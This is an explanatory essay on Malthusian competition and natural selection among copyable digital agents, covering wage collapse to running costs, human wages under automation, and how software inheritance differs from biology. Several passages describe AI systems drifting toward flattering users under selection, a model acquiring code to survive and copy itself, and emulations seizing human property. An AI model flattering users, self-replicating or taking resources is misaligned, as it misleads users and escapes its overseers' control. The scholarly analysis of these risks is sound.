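# Malthusian Competition and Evolution as Models for the Long-Run Future of Digital Agents

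## Malthus, natural selection and agents that can be copied

A digital agent is a program that pursues goals and can be copied by its owner or by itself. The term covers AI systems and brain emulations, which are software models of particular human brains. Nobody has yet built a brain emulation. Since the 1990s economists, philosophers and biologists have asked what would happen if such agents did much of the world's work and multiplied as fast as hardware became available. They have mostly reasoned from two old theories. Thomas Malthus's theory of population suggests that each agent's income would fall until it just covered the cost of running the agent. Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection suggests that the agents left would be the ones that multiply best, whatever their other traits. Such a future could be enormously productive and still contain little of what people care about.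 Critics dispute nearly every step in this reasoning.

### Malthus, and the two centuries that went the other way

Malthus wrote *An Essay on the Principle of Population* in 1798 against writers such as William Godwin, who expected society to go on improving without limit. Population, where nothing checks it, doubles every twenty-five years; Malthus took the figure from the United States, where food was plentiful and people married early. For food he allowed, as an assumption "far beyond the truth", that Britain might add its whole present harvest to its output every twenty-five years. With seven million people at the start, and food for seven million, a century looks like this:

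| Years elapsed | Population if nothing checks it (millions) | People the food can support (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 25 | 14 | 14 |
| 50 | 28 | 21 |
| 75 | 56 | 28 |
| 100 | 112 | 35 |

The missing 77 million never come into being, since people cannot live without food. Malthus used wages to explain how the gap closes. If a country can feed seven million people comfortably and its population grows to eight million, more labourers compete for the same work, so wages fall while food prices rise. Couples put off marriage and the population stops growing. Meanwhile, cheap labour leads farmers to hire more workers and cultivate new land until the food supply catches up. Life then becomes tolerable, people marry earlier and the cycle starts again. Income therefore never strays for long from a resting point that economists call a Malthusian equilibrium, where the population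 has grown until income only just covers subsistence.

Harvests have since grown far faster than Malthus allowed, but his argument does not depend on his harvest figures. Income per head grows at roughly the growth rate of output minus that of population, so the argument requires only that population can outgrow output and does so whenever people have something to spare.

For most of history, incomes behaved more or less as Malthus said. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences described stagnation as the norm for most of the human past when it awarded its 2025 economics prize for work on innovation and growth, as Reuters reported in *Mokyr, Aghion and Howitt win 2025 Nobel economics prize* (2025). Progress has been continuous only for the past two centuries, according to the Stockholm School of Economics' *Nobel insights on growth* (2025). Stagnation alone doesn't prove Malthus right, since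 slow invention could produce it too. The prizewinners explain why output took off, but the question that matters for digital agents is the separate one of why population failed to catch up.

A population that doubles every twenty-five years grows by about 2.8 per cent a year, so an economy growing at three per cent outpaces even the unchecked American population growth that Malthus described. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) identifies two limits on human population growth. A couple can produce only about one child a year, and the child needs about fifteen years to reach sexual maturity. People also want fewer children than they could have. Couples in rich countries have far fewer than they could support, and Bostrom interprets this as a temporary mismatch between inherited desires and modern conditions.

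The economist Robin Hanson had made a similar point in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He argued that a few centuries are only about a dozen generations, too few for selection to reshape human desires in favour of large families, but that a minority like the Hutterites, a religious group with about nine children per family, might eventually dominate. Malthus himself grew more hopeful about human restraint. Bostrom quotes his second edition, where Malthus describes the prospects as "far from being entirely disheartening".

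Software has neither brake built in. Bostrom estimates that a population of emulations could double in days or less. A population that doubled every week would grow by a factor of about 4.5 quadrillion in a year, so it would run out of machines long before the year was over.

### What a copy is

To create an emulation, or upload, Hanson suggests that researchers would first learn to model how each kind of small brain unit, such as a cell or synapse, responds to its neighbours. They would then record every unit and connection in one person's brain and run the whole model on a computer. Bostrom describes recording the brain by freezing it, slicing it, scanning the slices, and using software to reconstruct a three-dimensional map. Researchers would not need to understand how the brain thinks. Hanson compares the process to porting a program to a new machine without knowing how the program works.

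Once a mind is software, its owner can copy its complete state to a second machine while the original keeps running. The two minds are identical at first and diverge as their experiences differ. Unlike a child, a copy of a trained contract lawyer starts out already trained.

AI systems are already copied routinely. A trained model is a file of numbers (its weights), and any number of instances can run from the same file, given enough chips. In September 2026 OpenAI set roughly 10,000 concurrent agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and had a solution after about 88 hours. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), a theoretical paper by two economists at MIT, opens with this episode.

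Each running copy uses hardware, energy and bandwidth. The price of these is its running cost, the digital counterpart of human subsistence. A program, its copies and any successors made from them form a lineage. A single copy may learn a good deal, but it doesn't evolve in the Darwinian sense. Evolution appears in which lineages grow and what their later members are like.

### What natural selection requires

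Natural selection can occur without DNA. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions, which Dan Hendrycks applies to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Members of the population must differ (variation), later members must resemble the earlier ones they derive from (heredity, or "retention" in Hendrycks's more general term), and some variants must spread faster than others (differences in reproduction).

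Suppose two firms sell coding assistants, and one assistant flatters its users more. If customers enjoy the flattery and renew, and both firms model their next version on whichever assistant sold best, the assistants in use will grow more flattering over time. This can happen even if the programs have no goal of spreading and no engineer wants them to flatter users.

Even this short list may include more conditions than natural selection needs. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* (2026) uses simulations to argue that a population can evolve by selection even if its members never reproduce. If that is right, selection could also act on long-running programs that nobody copies.

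Fitness here means the rate at which a type multiplies relative to others, and a fitter type is not necessarily a better one. Bostrom remarks that if a plague killed every mammal, the pathogen would have proved fitter, but nothing good would have happened. He also notes that a man who wanted to maximise his offspring today should probably donate as much sperm as he can, which few people would consider a good life. Fitness also depends partly on laws, prices and other people's attitudes, so a trait that spreads under one set of conditions can die out under another.

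### Three senses of value drift

Value drift is change over time in the values of a population or lineage that nobody chose as such. The phrase covers selection among types, learning within a lineage, and plain chance. A formula from Lo and Zhao helps to keep these apart. If a population consists of lineages A and B, its average behaviour is

average = q × f_A + (1 − q) × f_B

where q is A's share of the population, and f_A and f_B are the probabilities that members of each lineage act in some particular way. To make up an example, let the act be spending a spare hour on music instead of paid work, with A at 0.4, B at 0.1 and the population split evenly. The average is 0.25. Years later somebody measures it again and finds 0.13.

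The average could have reached 0.13 in three ways. The first is selection, in which B multiplied faster until A made up only a tenth of the population, and every surviving agent is as musical as its ancestors were. In the second, the shares stayed even, but A's members learned from experience to play less and passed the habit on to their copies, until f_A had dropped to 0.16. In the third, a fire destroyed the data centre where most of A's copies ran and cut A's share to a tenth, although B had no advantage.

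The difference matters because a remedy for one cause may do nothing about another. Bostrom argues that error-correcting codes and careful checks could make copying mistakes negligible, but would not stop agents from changing as they grow, learn or acquire new abilities, or prevent selection among types that were present from the start. Hanson expects selection to work quickly until the population descends from the few originals with the most extreme values. After that, he expects the pace to depend on how fast values shift with age and circumstance.

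Chance can change the makeup of a population even without disasters such as fires. Biologists often illustrate this with the Moran process, a model that *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* (2026) adapts for its simulations. At each step, one randomly chosen individual dies and a newborn takes its place, with fitter individuals more likely to be the parent. Even when all types are equally fit, their shares change at random, and without new mutations one type eventually makes up the whole population. This takes a very long time in a large population, but a population of copies may be effectively smaller than it looks. Instances of one lineage share weights and infrastructure, as Lo and Zhao (2026) stress in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, so a single failure can hit all of them at once.

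### From Butler to evolvable AI

In June 1863, less than four years after *On the Origin of Species*, the future novelist Samuel Butler applied Darwin's theory to machines in a letter to *The Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, titled *Darwin Among the Machines*. He wrote that usefulness to humans plays the role among machines that natural selection plays among plants and animals. He thought machines would treat people kindly, much as people treat their horses and dogs, because machines could not reproduce without human help. He then called for the destruction of every machine. Butler wrote about selection and dependence, but not about the Malthusian pressure of population on resources.

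Farmer and Belin (1991), in *Artificial Life*, predicted that within fifty to a hundred years humans would design organisms able to reproduce and evolve. Their closest existing example was the computer virus, which copied itself but changed mainly when a human programmer rewrote it. They expected control over this redesign to pass gradually from people to the artificial organisms.

Hanson added economics to the argument in 1994. His emulations have to earn a living, so cheap copying lowers their wages, and low wages select for particular values. Ten years later, Bostrom asked what this competition might eliminate, and his candidates included consciousness. Hendrycks applied the argument to the AI systems that companies and armies build. *Evolvable AI* (2026), by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, distinguished "breeder" scenarios, where humans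 set the criteria of success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where success is whatever spreads in an open environment. The philosopher Maarten Boudry objected that they overstate how close the danger is. They replied in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that the stakes are too high to wait for certainty.

An emulation begins as a person, with a person's attachments, so the worry is that selection would strip these away. When the discussion moved to AI systems, it became much less clear what there was to lose, because an AI system begins with whatever its training happened to produce.

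### The argument in five steps

Stated in full, the argument runs:

1. Copying is fast. A new digital agent takes moments to make once the hardware exists, and it needs no upbringing.
2. Resources are finite. Chips and energy cannot double every week for long. Even settling space in all directions at the speed of light would add resources only polynomially, Bostrom notes, while unchecked copying is exponential.
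3. Income falls to running cost. While a copy earns more than it costs to run, somebody gains by making another, and the extra copies push pay down until the gain is gone.
4. Small differences in fitness then decide who remains. Slightly cheaper or more productive types crowd out the rest.
5. Values that cost resources disappear. An agent that spends part of its income on anything that doesn't help it multiply loses ground to one that doesn't.

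The fourth step relies on compounding. A type that starts as one agent in a thousand and multiplies one per cent faster per generation than everybody else becomes the majority after about 700 generations. That takes about 17,000 years for humans, at twenty-five years a generation, but less than two years for agents that produce a new generation every day.

A critic can dispute each step separately. It is hard to deny that software can be copied quickly, but factories still have to make the chips, so the number of agents can grow no faster than the hardware. Resources are finite, but that doesn't rule out output also growing very quickly over the next few decades. Incomes fall only if somebody is free to make the extra copies, and a law or a cartel of owners could prevent that. Hanson replies that a few willing copiers would be enough to bring incomes down.

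Selection depends less on poverty than the numbered list implies. Types that multiply faster also gain share during a boom, when every agent is rich. Once income falls to running cost, slower types can no longer get by while their share shrinks. If all agents were exact copies of one original and stayed that way, there would be no differences for selection to act on, however poor they were.

The last step is the most open to dispute, because it holds only for values that use more resources than they bring in. Hanson himself expects leisure to survive where it raises long-run productivity enough to make up for the time it takes. In Lo and Zhao's model of human and AI populations, helping humans slows an AI lineage's immediate growth, but the habit can still spread because, after a shared failure, people preferentially restore the systems that helped them. This advantage lasts while AI systems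 need people to restore them, and it can vanish once they can restore themselves.

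## How free copying pushes income down to running costs

The claim that income falls to running cost is ordinary supply and demand applied to workers that can be copied. The first copies take the best-paid work and each further copy takes slightly less valuable work, so the going wage falls. Each copy also needs a machine to run on, so more copies push up the rent on machines. Copying stops being profitable once the wage has fallen to the cost of running another copy.

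Suppose, for illustration, that the hourly wage is 10/√N dollars when N copies are working, and that factories can supply any number of machines that each cost one dollar an hour to run.

| Copies at work (N) | Hourly wage ($) | All wages together ($ an hour) | Left after running costs ($ an hour) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.00 | 10 | 9 |
| 4 | 5.00 | 20 | 16 |
| 25 | 2.00 | 50 | 25 |
| 64 | 1.25 | 80 | 16 |
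| 100 | 1.00 | 100 | 0 |

If the number of copies doubles every day, one copy becomes 64 after six days and 128 after seven. The wage falls to running cost at 100 copies, so this takes less than a week. Each copy then earns a tenth of what the first one did, although together they earn ten times as much.

Better technology doesn't help the copies for long. If an invention doubles what each of them can earn, to 20/√N, two more days of doubling bring the population to 400 and the wage back to one dollar. Cheaper hardware lowers their pay, because the wage can then fall further before it reaches the running cost.

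Now suppose that only 25 machines exist. The wage stays at two dollars, but people who want to run copies bid against each other until a machine also costs about two dollars an hour. The wage still equals the running cost, but at a higher level, and the owners of the machines keep the difference. Something like this may already be happening. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel remarked in a June 2026 interview that an H100, an Nvidia chip used for AI, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though the world had far more computing power and better chips. He attributed this to smarter models making an hour on any chip more valuable.

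### Hanson's contract lawyer

Hanson worked out this mechanism for emulations in 1994. He assumed that they would arrive before anyone could write human-level AI from scratch, so the economy would still need minds like ours. His example is a contract lawyer who has become an emulation and doesn't care whether more of her exist. Somebody offers to pay for a copy. She would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would start without them. Hanson thinks she might well agree if she expects the copy to find its life worth living, which depends on whether its wages and any starting savings cover some minimum standard. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy doesn't need a gift, because it can borrow the price of its brain and body and repay the loan from its earnings.

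Most emulations might refuse such an offer, but those who accept go on copying until wages drop to their own minimum. In the table, a lawyer who insists on two dollars an hour stops at 25 copies, while a lawyer content with $1.25 continues to 64 and undercuts her. Hanson concludes that pay in contract law would quickly fall to about the lowest wage that any one capable lawyer accepts, and that a large fraction of all contract lawyers would be copies of that person. Pay would fall more slowly in trades in which no emulation has trained, but it would still fall, because lenders would finance copies to learn any trade whose pay covered the cost of training.

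He acknowledged that several things could slow the fall in income. Labour markets take time to absorb newcomers, and a huge family of copies may think too much alike for creative work. Early emulations would also lack good bodies, so he expected human janitors to keep their jobs longer than human programmers.

Two limits could end the expansion. It would reach a "values limit" if almost no capable emulation thought further copies worth making at the prevailing wage. It would reach a "subsistence limit" if any further cut in living standards lowered productivity so much that emulations couldn't afford even the reduced standard. With today's values the first limit would come well before the second, because few productive people would work for bare subsistence. But Hanson expected values to change. Low wages favour people who are willing to accept them, and investors would look for such people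 because they are the most likely to repay a loan. Most emulations would therefore come to value life even when it is hard or short. For example, a copy made for a risky venture will probably run out of money and lose its hardware. Many people would call that death, but Hanson expected most emulations to see it as no worse than forgetting a party because they had drunk too much.

He also claimed that total wealth would rise, counting the market value of everything from land and company shares to the emulations' own earning power. The table shows the same pattern, with total wages rising as individual wages fall. Ordinary people who held shares in the firms that lend to emulations could stop working and still grow richer. Hanson therefore advised governments to tax emulations rather than ban them, and to compensate whoever lost out. He conceded in a footnote that, counted per copy, this would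 tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich. He claimed that almost everyone could gain, but whether they would depends on who owns the shares when wages fall, and he admitted that political systems often miss bargains of this kind.

### Why people escaped and copies would not

If a human population doubles every 25 years and its economy doubles every 20, then after a century the economy is 32 times as large, the population is 16 times as large, and the average person is twice as rich. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson guessed that an emulation economy would double every month. If the population of emulations doubled every day, it would still grow at about thirty times the economy's rate.

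Bostrom identified two limits on human population growth, slow reproduction and a weak desire for offspring. The second is more surprising, because welfare states would keep alive any number of children a couple couldn't support, yet hardly anyone takes advantage of this. Bostrom thinks that if technology and society stayed as they are, people would eventually evolve a direct desire for descendants or a strong dislike of contraception, and that a culture favouring large families might spread even sooner. Copying removes the first limit, and a few emulations who want many copies are enough to overcome the second, since their copies soon outnumber everyone else.

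This also explains why Bostrom expects a guaranteed-income scheme to go bankrupt if copying is unlimited, however fast the economy grows. Ordinarily people stop making copies when the next one couldn't earn enough to cover its running costs, but a guaranteed income removes that limit. Suppose a government promises every emulation a dollar a day. There are a thousand emulations at first, and their number doubles every week. The scheme initially costs a thousand dollars a day. Thirty weeks later it costs about a trillion dollars a day, roughly three times what the world economy now produces.

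Settling space would not delay the fall in income for long. If settlers spread in every direction at the speed of light, they occupy a sphere whose volume grows as the cube of time. Between the thousandth and the eleven-hundredth year, that volume increases by a third. Even humans, if they doubled every 25 years, would outgrow the sphere, multiplying sixteenfold in the same century. Agents that doubled daily would multiply sixteenfold in four days if they had enough hardware. In practice they wouldn't have enough, so their numbers would grow only as fast as the supply of hardware, and their incomes would stay at the level of their running costs.

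### Who makes the copies, and who keeps the pay

All of this takes for granted that many suppliers compete, that nobody limits copying, and that copies keep what they earn.

If one owner controlled every copy in the table, she would stop at 25, where the sum left after running costs is largest, and the wage would stay at two dollars. Hanson suggested that families of copies might centralise their copying decisions in this way to control prices, much as software firms charge more than the cost of one more download. A handful of AI companies with secret weights could try the same, at least until a rival trained something as good. Theft would undermine any such arrangement, because a thief could make millions of copies from a single stolen one.

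A legal limit on copying could also hold wages up. In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007), Hanson argued with the bioethicist James Hughes, who had called his scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hanson insisted that the only way to keep emulations' wages far above the cost of creating them is to prevent the vast majority of them from existing. In the table, a wage of five dollars means four copies instead of a hundred. Economics can't determine whether the 96 copies that are never made have lost anything, which is a question of population ethics.

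The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, disputed the assumption that copies keep their pay, but not the Malthusian core of *The Age of Em*. His release-day review for Econlib quotes the central passage, in which competition lowers wages to nearly the full cost of the hardware. It also quotes Hanson's corollary that talent would earn little extra pay, because the best lawyer can be as plentiful as anyone else, and that employers would therefore hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now.

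Caplan expected emulations to be enslaved. In a later Econlib post (2016), he argued that most people wouldn't see emulations as human, so the law wouldn't either, and whoever created them would choose both the brains and the conditions. An owner could run a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives, see how much they managed, and hold every later copy to that standard. In his Econlib list of ten criticisms, Caplan added that owners would copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life, and could threaten them with hunger and pain. He noted that Stalin's nuclear scientists built the bomb while fearing execution.

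Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that most people in history haven't been slaves, even where competition was fierce. Threats of pain seem to work mainly for routine physical labour. For work that takes initiative or careful thought, he proposed the few hundred most productive people alive as the best comparison, and nobody gets results from them by torture. In another post, *Caplan Debate Status*, he pointed out that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment or die against their will.

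Hanson has the better evidence on what makes workers productive, but that doesn't settle who would own the copies. The wage mechanism doesn't depend much on ownership, because an owner makes another copy whenever customers will pay more than it costs to run, regardless of whether the copy finds its life worth living. Slavery would therefore remove the lower limit that Hanson thinks the copies' values place on wages, leaving only the cost of subsistence. AI systems are already in roughly this position, since companies run the copies and collect the revenue, apart from some experiments with agents that pay for their own computing.

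Caplan also called the monthly doubling time Hanson's "single craziest claim". He expected zoning laws, scarce resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks to get in the way, and said he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's annual growth rate. Hanson replied that such obstacles also delayed farming and industry, and that people eventually overcame them. Who is right hardly matters for wages. If everything except computers grew slowly, a growing number of copies would have less to work with, and pay would fall sooner. If the supply of computers were the bottleneck, copying would slow, but the benefit would go to the owners of the computers.

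### Would human wages fall too?

So far the falling wage has belonged to the digital agents. Economists disagree about what happens to the people who compete with them.

Writing for Epoch AI, a research group, in January 2025, Matthew Barnett argued that human wages could end up below what it costs to stay alive. He starts from a standard formula for output:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, where a + b + c = 1

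L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, W is land, and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output. AI that can do any human job has the same effect as an enormous increase in labour. If capital grows as fast as labour but land can't, output grows by less than the workforce and the wage falls. With an illustrative exponent of 0.1 for land, a millionfold increase in both labour and capital cuts the wage to about a quarter of its original level.

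Barnett expects better technology to offset this for many years, but not forever, because productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply output per worker by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In an economy of humans alone, starvation would eventually shrink the workforce and bring wages back up to subsistence. AI systems don't eat, so wages could settle at the systems' running cost while computers competed with farms for land. Barnett put the chance of human wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He argues that comparative advantage, a common reply to this worry, ensures that people can gain from trade but not that their wages will buy enough food.

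The economist Philip Trammell thinks that theory alone cannot settle whether wages would rise or fall. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (2025), he agrees that full automation would greatly raise output and greatly reduce the share of it that goes to workers. The average wage depends on both, so it could move either way. Trammell argues that if a robot could do a person's job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity, a kilowatt-hour would produce so much of value that it would become expensive. As in the case of the 25 machines, running costs would be high, so replacing a person would cost a lot.

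His results depend on whether machines replace people perfectly and on what happens to output when labour and capital both double.

| If labour and capital both double, output… | Machines replace people perfectly | Machines can do everything, but people still add a little something |
| --- | --- | --- |
| less than doubles | Wages fall | Unclear |
| exactly doubles | Unclear | Wages rise |
| more than doubles | Wages rise | Wages rise |

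Trammell considers the middle row a fair approximation, because natural resources currently take only a small share of output. He adds that even the optimistic entry in that row can fail to hold, because investors can put capital either into tools for human workers or into production that uses no humans. If technology for production without humans improves much faster, investors move their capital there, workers are left with hardly any tools, and wages fall towards zero.

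Barnett commented under the essay, correctly, that he and Trammell had identified almost the same conditions. They differ mainly over how likely those conditions are. Trammell limits his approximation to economies not too far from the present one, whereas the Malthusian argument is about an economy that copying has changed so far that land and energy run short. Trammell could therefore be right about the first decades and Barnett about what follows.

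*We Won't be Missed*, by the Yale economist Restrepo (2025), differs from Barnett in a similar way. In the paper, a person's wage settles at the value of the computing power needed to do that person's work. Wages stay positive and are higher on average than before human-level AI, because Restrepo assumes that computing power grows without bound and that output grows in step with it, so a fixed supply of land never limits output. Labour's share of income still goes to zero. He cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain and a long-run ceiling of 10^54 for all computers, so eight billion brains would add a negligible amount to the total.

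*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) modifies this account for physical work, which is much harder to automate than mathematics. If automating some essential physical jobs takes too much computing power, people go on doing them and keep a positive share of income for a long time, or indefinitely if computing power stops growing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) instead distinguishes tasks by whether anybody can measure their results. Pay for measurable tasks falls towards the cost of computing, while other tasks keep a premium only until somebody finds a way to measure their results.

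Forecasts differ as much as the models do. After discussing Restrepo's paper on the podcast *Justified Posteriors*, one of the two economists who host it gave a 71 per cent chance that real wages will be higher a century after human-level AI than they are today. That is hard to reconcile with Barnett's estimate of a two in three chance that wages will be below subsistence by 2125.

### Wages and wealth

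Low wages don't have to mean low incomes, because people can also live on what they own. For this reason, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect living standards to soar even as wages collapse.

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, written around 2001, treats intelligent machines as additional workers whose price falls with the price of computers. With computer prices halving every two years and otherwise cautious assumptions, economic growth rises from 4.3 to 45 per cent a year, and the economy doubles every 18 months. Once machines can do any job, human wages fall along with computer prices. Over six years, a worker's wage would drop to an eighth of its original level, while somebody who owned a fixed fraction of the economy would become sixteen times as rich. Human wages could rise again if customers placed a special value on human service,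 for instance as a mark of status. Trammell considers that possibility in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) and concludes that it probably won't keep labour's share of income high, partly because people have limited time and an hour spent at a concert can't be spent enjoying what machines provide.

Digital agents would also differ in wealth. An early emulation that saved its money and didn't copy itself could live comfortably on the returns while those around it earned only their running costs. If it divided its savings among a hundred copies, each would start with one per cent. As Hanson pointed out to Hughes, this makes it hard to say who is poor. A large family of copies may be among the richest agents if counted as one, even though its individual members are the poorest. Humans would have far higher incomes per head than emulations, but many humans would be poorer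 relative to subsistence because a human costs so much more to keep alive.

Hughes's main objection was political. He owned some mutual funds, but he thought most people had little confidence that such a boom would leave them better off. He wanted a basic income for everyone. If that included emulations, it would face Bostrom's bankruptcy problem unless something also limited copying. For humans alone, it might be easily affordable, as long as they or their governments could still collect a share of the machines' output.

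Caplan doubted that humans could keep their property for long. Emulations running at high speed would live through millennia in a single human year. He calculated that if each generation of them had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, the risk would be around 40 per cent a year. Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and no guarantee, and that he could say little about what would happen after the year or two that the age of emulations might last. That concession matters a good deal to anyone who expects to live on dividends for several decades.

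## Which features of biological inheritance carry over to software

When pay falls to the cost of running an agent, agents that earn less than their rivals stop multiplying. The makeup of the population many generations later depends on heredity, meaning how closely new agents resemble the ones they come from. An organism inherits genes from one or two parents, with a few errors, and starts life knowing almost nothing. Hardly any of this is true of software. Some of the differences weaken the comparison with evolution, but others could make selection faster than in nature.

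### Copying accuracy

*The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, gives the error rate of DNA copying as one letter in 100,000 before the cell's proofreading and repair, and one in ten billion or less afterward. But human DNA has about three billion letters and is copied many times between generations, so every child still carries dozens of new mutations.

A computer can check a copy before running it. It calculates short fingerprints of the original file and the copy, using a formula whose result changes completely if a single bit changes, and discards the copy if the fingerprints don't match. With a 256-bit fingerprint, a damaged copy has about one chance in 10^77 of passing.

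Bostrom argues that advanced agents could make random mutation negligible by checking copies for errors. Anyone about to run a new emulation could verify several times that it matches the original. He also suggests encrypting the instructions of self-copying machines, so that a random error would almost certainly leave a copy unable to reproduce instead of changing it slightly. Boudry and Friederich note that digital error rates vary with the equipment and that even cosmic rays can cause errors, but a check catches these errors whatever their cause.

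Exact copying removes the new variation that evolution usually relies on. But if the population starts out mixed, exact copying strengthens selection, because a type's offspring keep any advantage it has. Suppose one type multiplies 1 per cent faster per generation than the rest, but 2 per cent of its offspring are of another type. Its share shrinks, since 1.01 × 0.98 is less than one. If all its offspring are true copies, its share grows until hardly any other agents are left.

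### How much selection it takes

Competition among things that copy themselves isn't enough to produce complex adaptations, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) argued in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*. He was answering the claim that selection pressure exists wherever competitors with heritable traits share limited resources. Yudkowsky wanted to know how much pressure, and turned to Price's equation, a basic result in evolutionary theory:

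change in the average trait = covariance of the trait with relative fitness

The covariance is large only if agents differ a lot in both the trait and how fast they multiply, and the two are correlated. Suppose half of all coding assistants flatter the user in 20 per cent of their answers and half in 60 per cent, and the more flattering kind leaves 1.1 successors for every 0.9 left by the other. The average rate of flattery rises from 40 to 42 per cent in one generation. If the two rates had been 39.9 and 40.1 per cent, the same difference in growth would have raised the average by 0.01 percentage points.

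In this simple form, the equation also assumes that successors resemble their parents, which is mostly untrue of corporations. They compete, go bankrupt and occasionally spin off new companies, but because a chief executive can't be copied, a spin-off may have little in common with its parent. If the resemblance fades after four generations, no more than four generations' worth of selection can accumulate. DNA is still copied accurately after millions of generations. By Yudkowsky's figures, a gene with a 3 per cent advantage takes 768 generations to spread. Only then can a second gene that depends on it begin to spread, and complex organs need many such rounds.

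Yudkowsky's other example was the nanodevice, an imagined molecular-scale machine that copies itself. It has the opposite problem, because with encrypted instructions it would copy itself perfectly and there would be almost no variation. It would also run out of material after a few generations, and selection can't continue unless much of the population keeps dying and making room.

Digital agents would meet the same limit. One agent becomes a billion after thirty doublings, but in thirty generations a type that multiplies 1 per cent faster goes only from one in a thousand to about 1.35 in a thousand. After that, the outcome depends on how often agents are replaced. In a Malthusian equilibrium, owners shut down agents that no longer cover their running costs and give the machines to agents that do. This provides the deaths that Yudkowsky's argument says are missing among nanodevices, which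 would be made of something like diamond and would hardly ever wear out.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that selection can do great harm without building anything complex. If one self-copying machine loses the circuit that makes it stop, its descendants can fill all the available space in a single step of selection. Yudkowsky showed that evolution needs many accurate generations to create an eye or a wing, but the commenter's point matters more for digital agents. The Malthusian worry is mostly that values will disappear, and selection can cause that if some agents already lack them.

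### Where new variants come from

If copying produces no new variants, somebody has to make them. At present, engineers make most of them, changing models deliberately and with some idea of what each change will do. Boudry and Friederich therefore expect AI systems to change in large leaps, sometimes through complete redesigns, whereas organisms mostly change in small steps. They expect the same if AI systems start to redesign themselves.

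The family trees of AI models show signs of deliberate change. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) compared the labels and descriptions of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and adapt one another's. Models adapted from the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. Random changes would have had the opposite effect, because each model would have changed in a different way. Developers were evidently making similar changes. For example, they dropped most languages and kept English, and wrote documentation about half as long as the parent's. Because the data are labels, some of which software fills in automatically, they are better evidence of developers' habits than of how the models behave.

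Random mutation may still be useful. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) argues that random changes to a model's weights make that model worse, but that a swarm of mutated models could outperform a swarm of unmutated copies because its members differ from one another. An owner who wanted mutations could add them deliberately.

Yudkowsky compared the contributions of design and selection in bits. People design the complex features of a corporation, which may take hundreds of bits to specify, and selection through bankruptcy adds a handful more. Similarly, if a laboratory today trains eight versions of an AI model and keeps the best, its choice contributes three bits. Nearly everything else comes from the engineers and the training data.

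This also affects what counts as a generation. Copying a model takes moments, but a million identical copies are all one generation in evolutionary terms because nothing heritable has changed. Lo and Zhao count each cycle of improvement as a generation, which can take months for a large model trained from scratch and perhaps minutes for an agent that edits its own instructions. One IBM model on Hugging Face had 146 descendants when Laufer and colleagues took their snapshot, but its family spanned only five generations, far fewer than the 768 in Yudkowsky's example.

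### Learned traits, borrowed parts and sex

A child doesn't inherit its mother's knowledge of tax law. In the early nineteenth century Jean-Baptiste Lamarck proposed that organisms pass on what they acquire during their lives, but biologists later rejected the idea. The biologist Gilestro (2026) observes in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* that it is trivially true for software, because every copy of a weight file includes the changes made by training. A press release on *Evolvable AI* from HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, gives this as one reason AI could evolve so fast. In formal models, too, inherited learning can speed up adaptation enormously.

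Harmful traits are inherited in the same way. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that if an agent adds a faulty tool to its library, its successors inherit the fault. Useful lessons can also go out of date. *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments* (de Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen, 2026) found that whether inherited learning helps depends on how the environment changes. In one of its simulated worlds, the goal switches to the opposite direction every generation, so an agent that starts with its parent's habits sets off the wrong way unless it has a sensor that detects the goal.

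Software can also take parts from lineages it isn't related to. Bacteria do this when they pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from quite different bacteria. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) describes a possible counterpart, suggested by Müller and colleagues, in which a language model predicts what abilities it needs to survive and copy itself, then finds suitable code and incorporates it. Developers already borrow each other's techniques and train models on the output of other firms' models. Boudry and Friederich think natural selection "loses traction" when lineages mix like this. That is true of selection among lineages, because a useful trait can spread while the lineage it came from dies out. But the traits still compete, and those that are easy to borrow have an advantage.

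The closest software equivalent of sex is merging, in which developers average the weights of two or more models. Gilestro trained three specialists from the same seven-billion-parameter model, on list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic. A merged model scored 87 per cent overall, against 81 per cent for the best specialist. Biologists call this the Fisher–Muller effect, in which sex can bring together useful traits that arose in different individuals. On deliberately hard tasks, the merged model only matched the best specialist, at 41 per cent, because averaging diluted each specialist's skill. Sending each question to the right specialist instead raised the score to 50 per cent.

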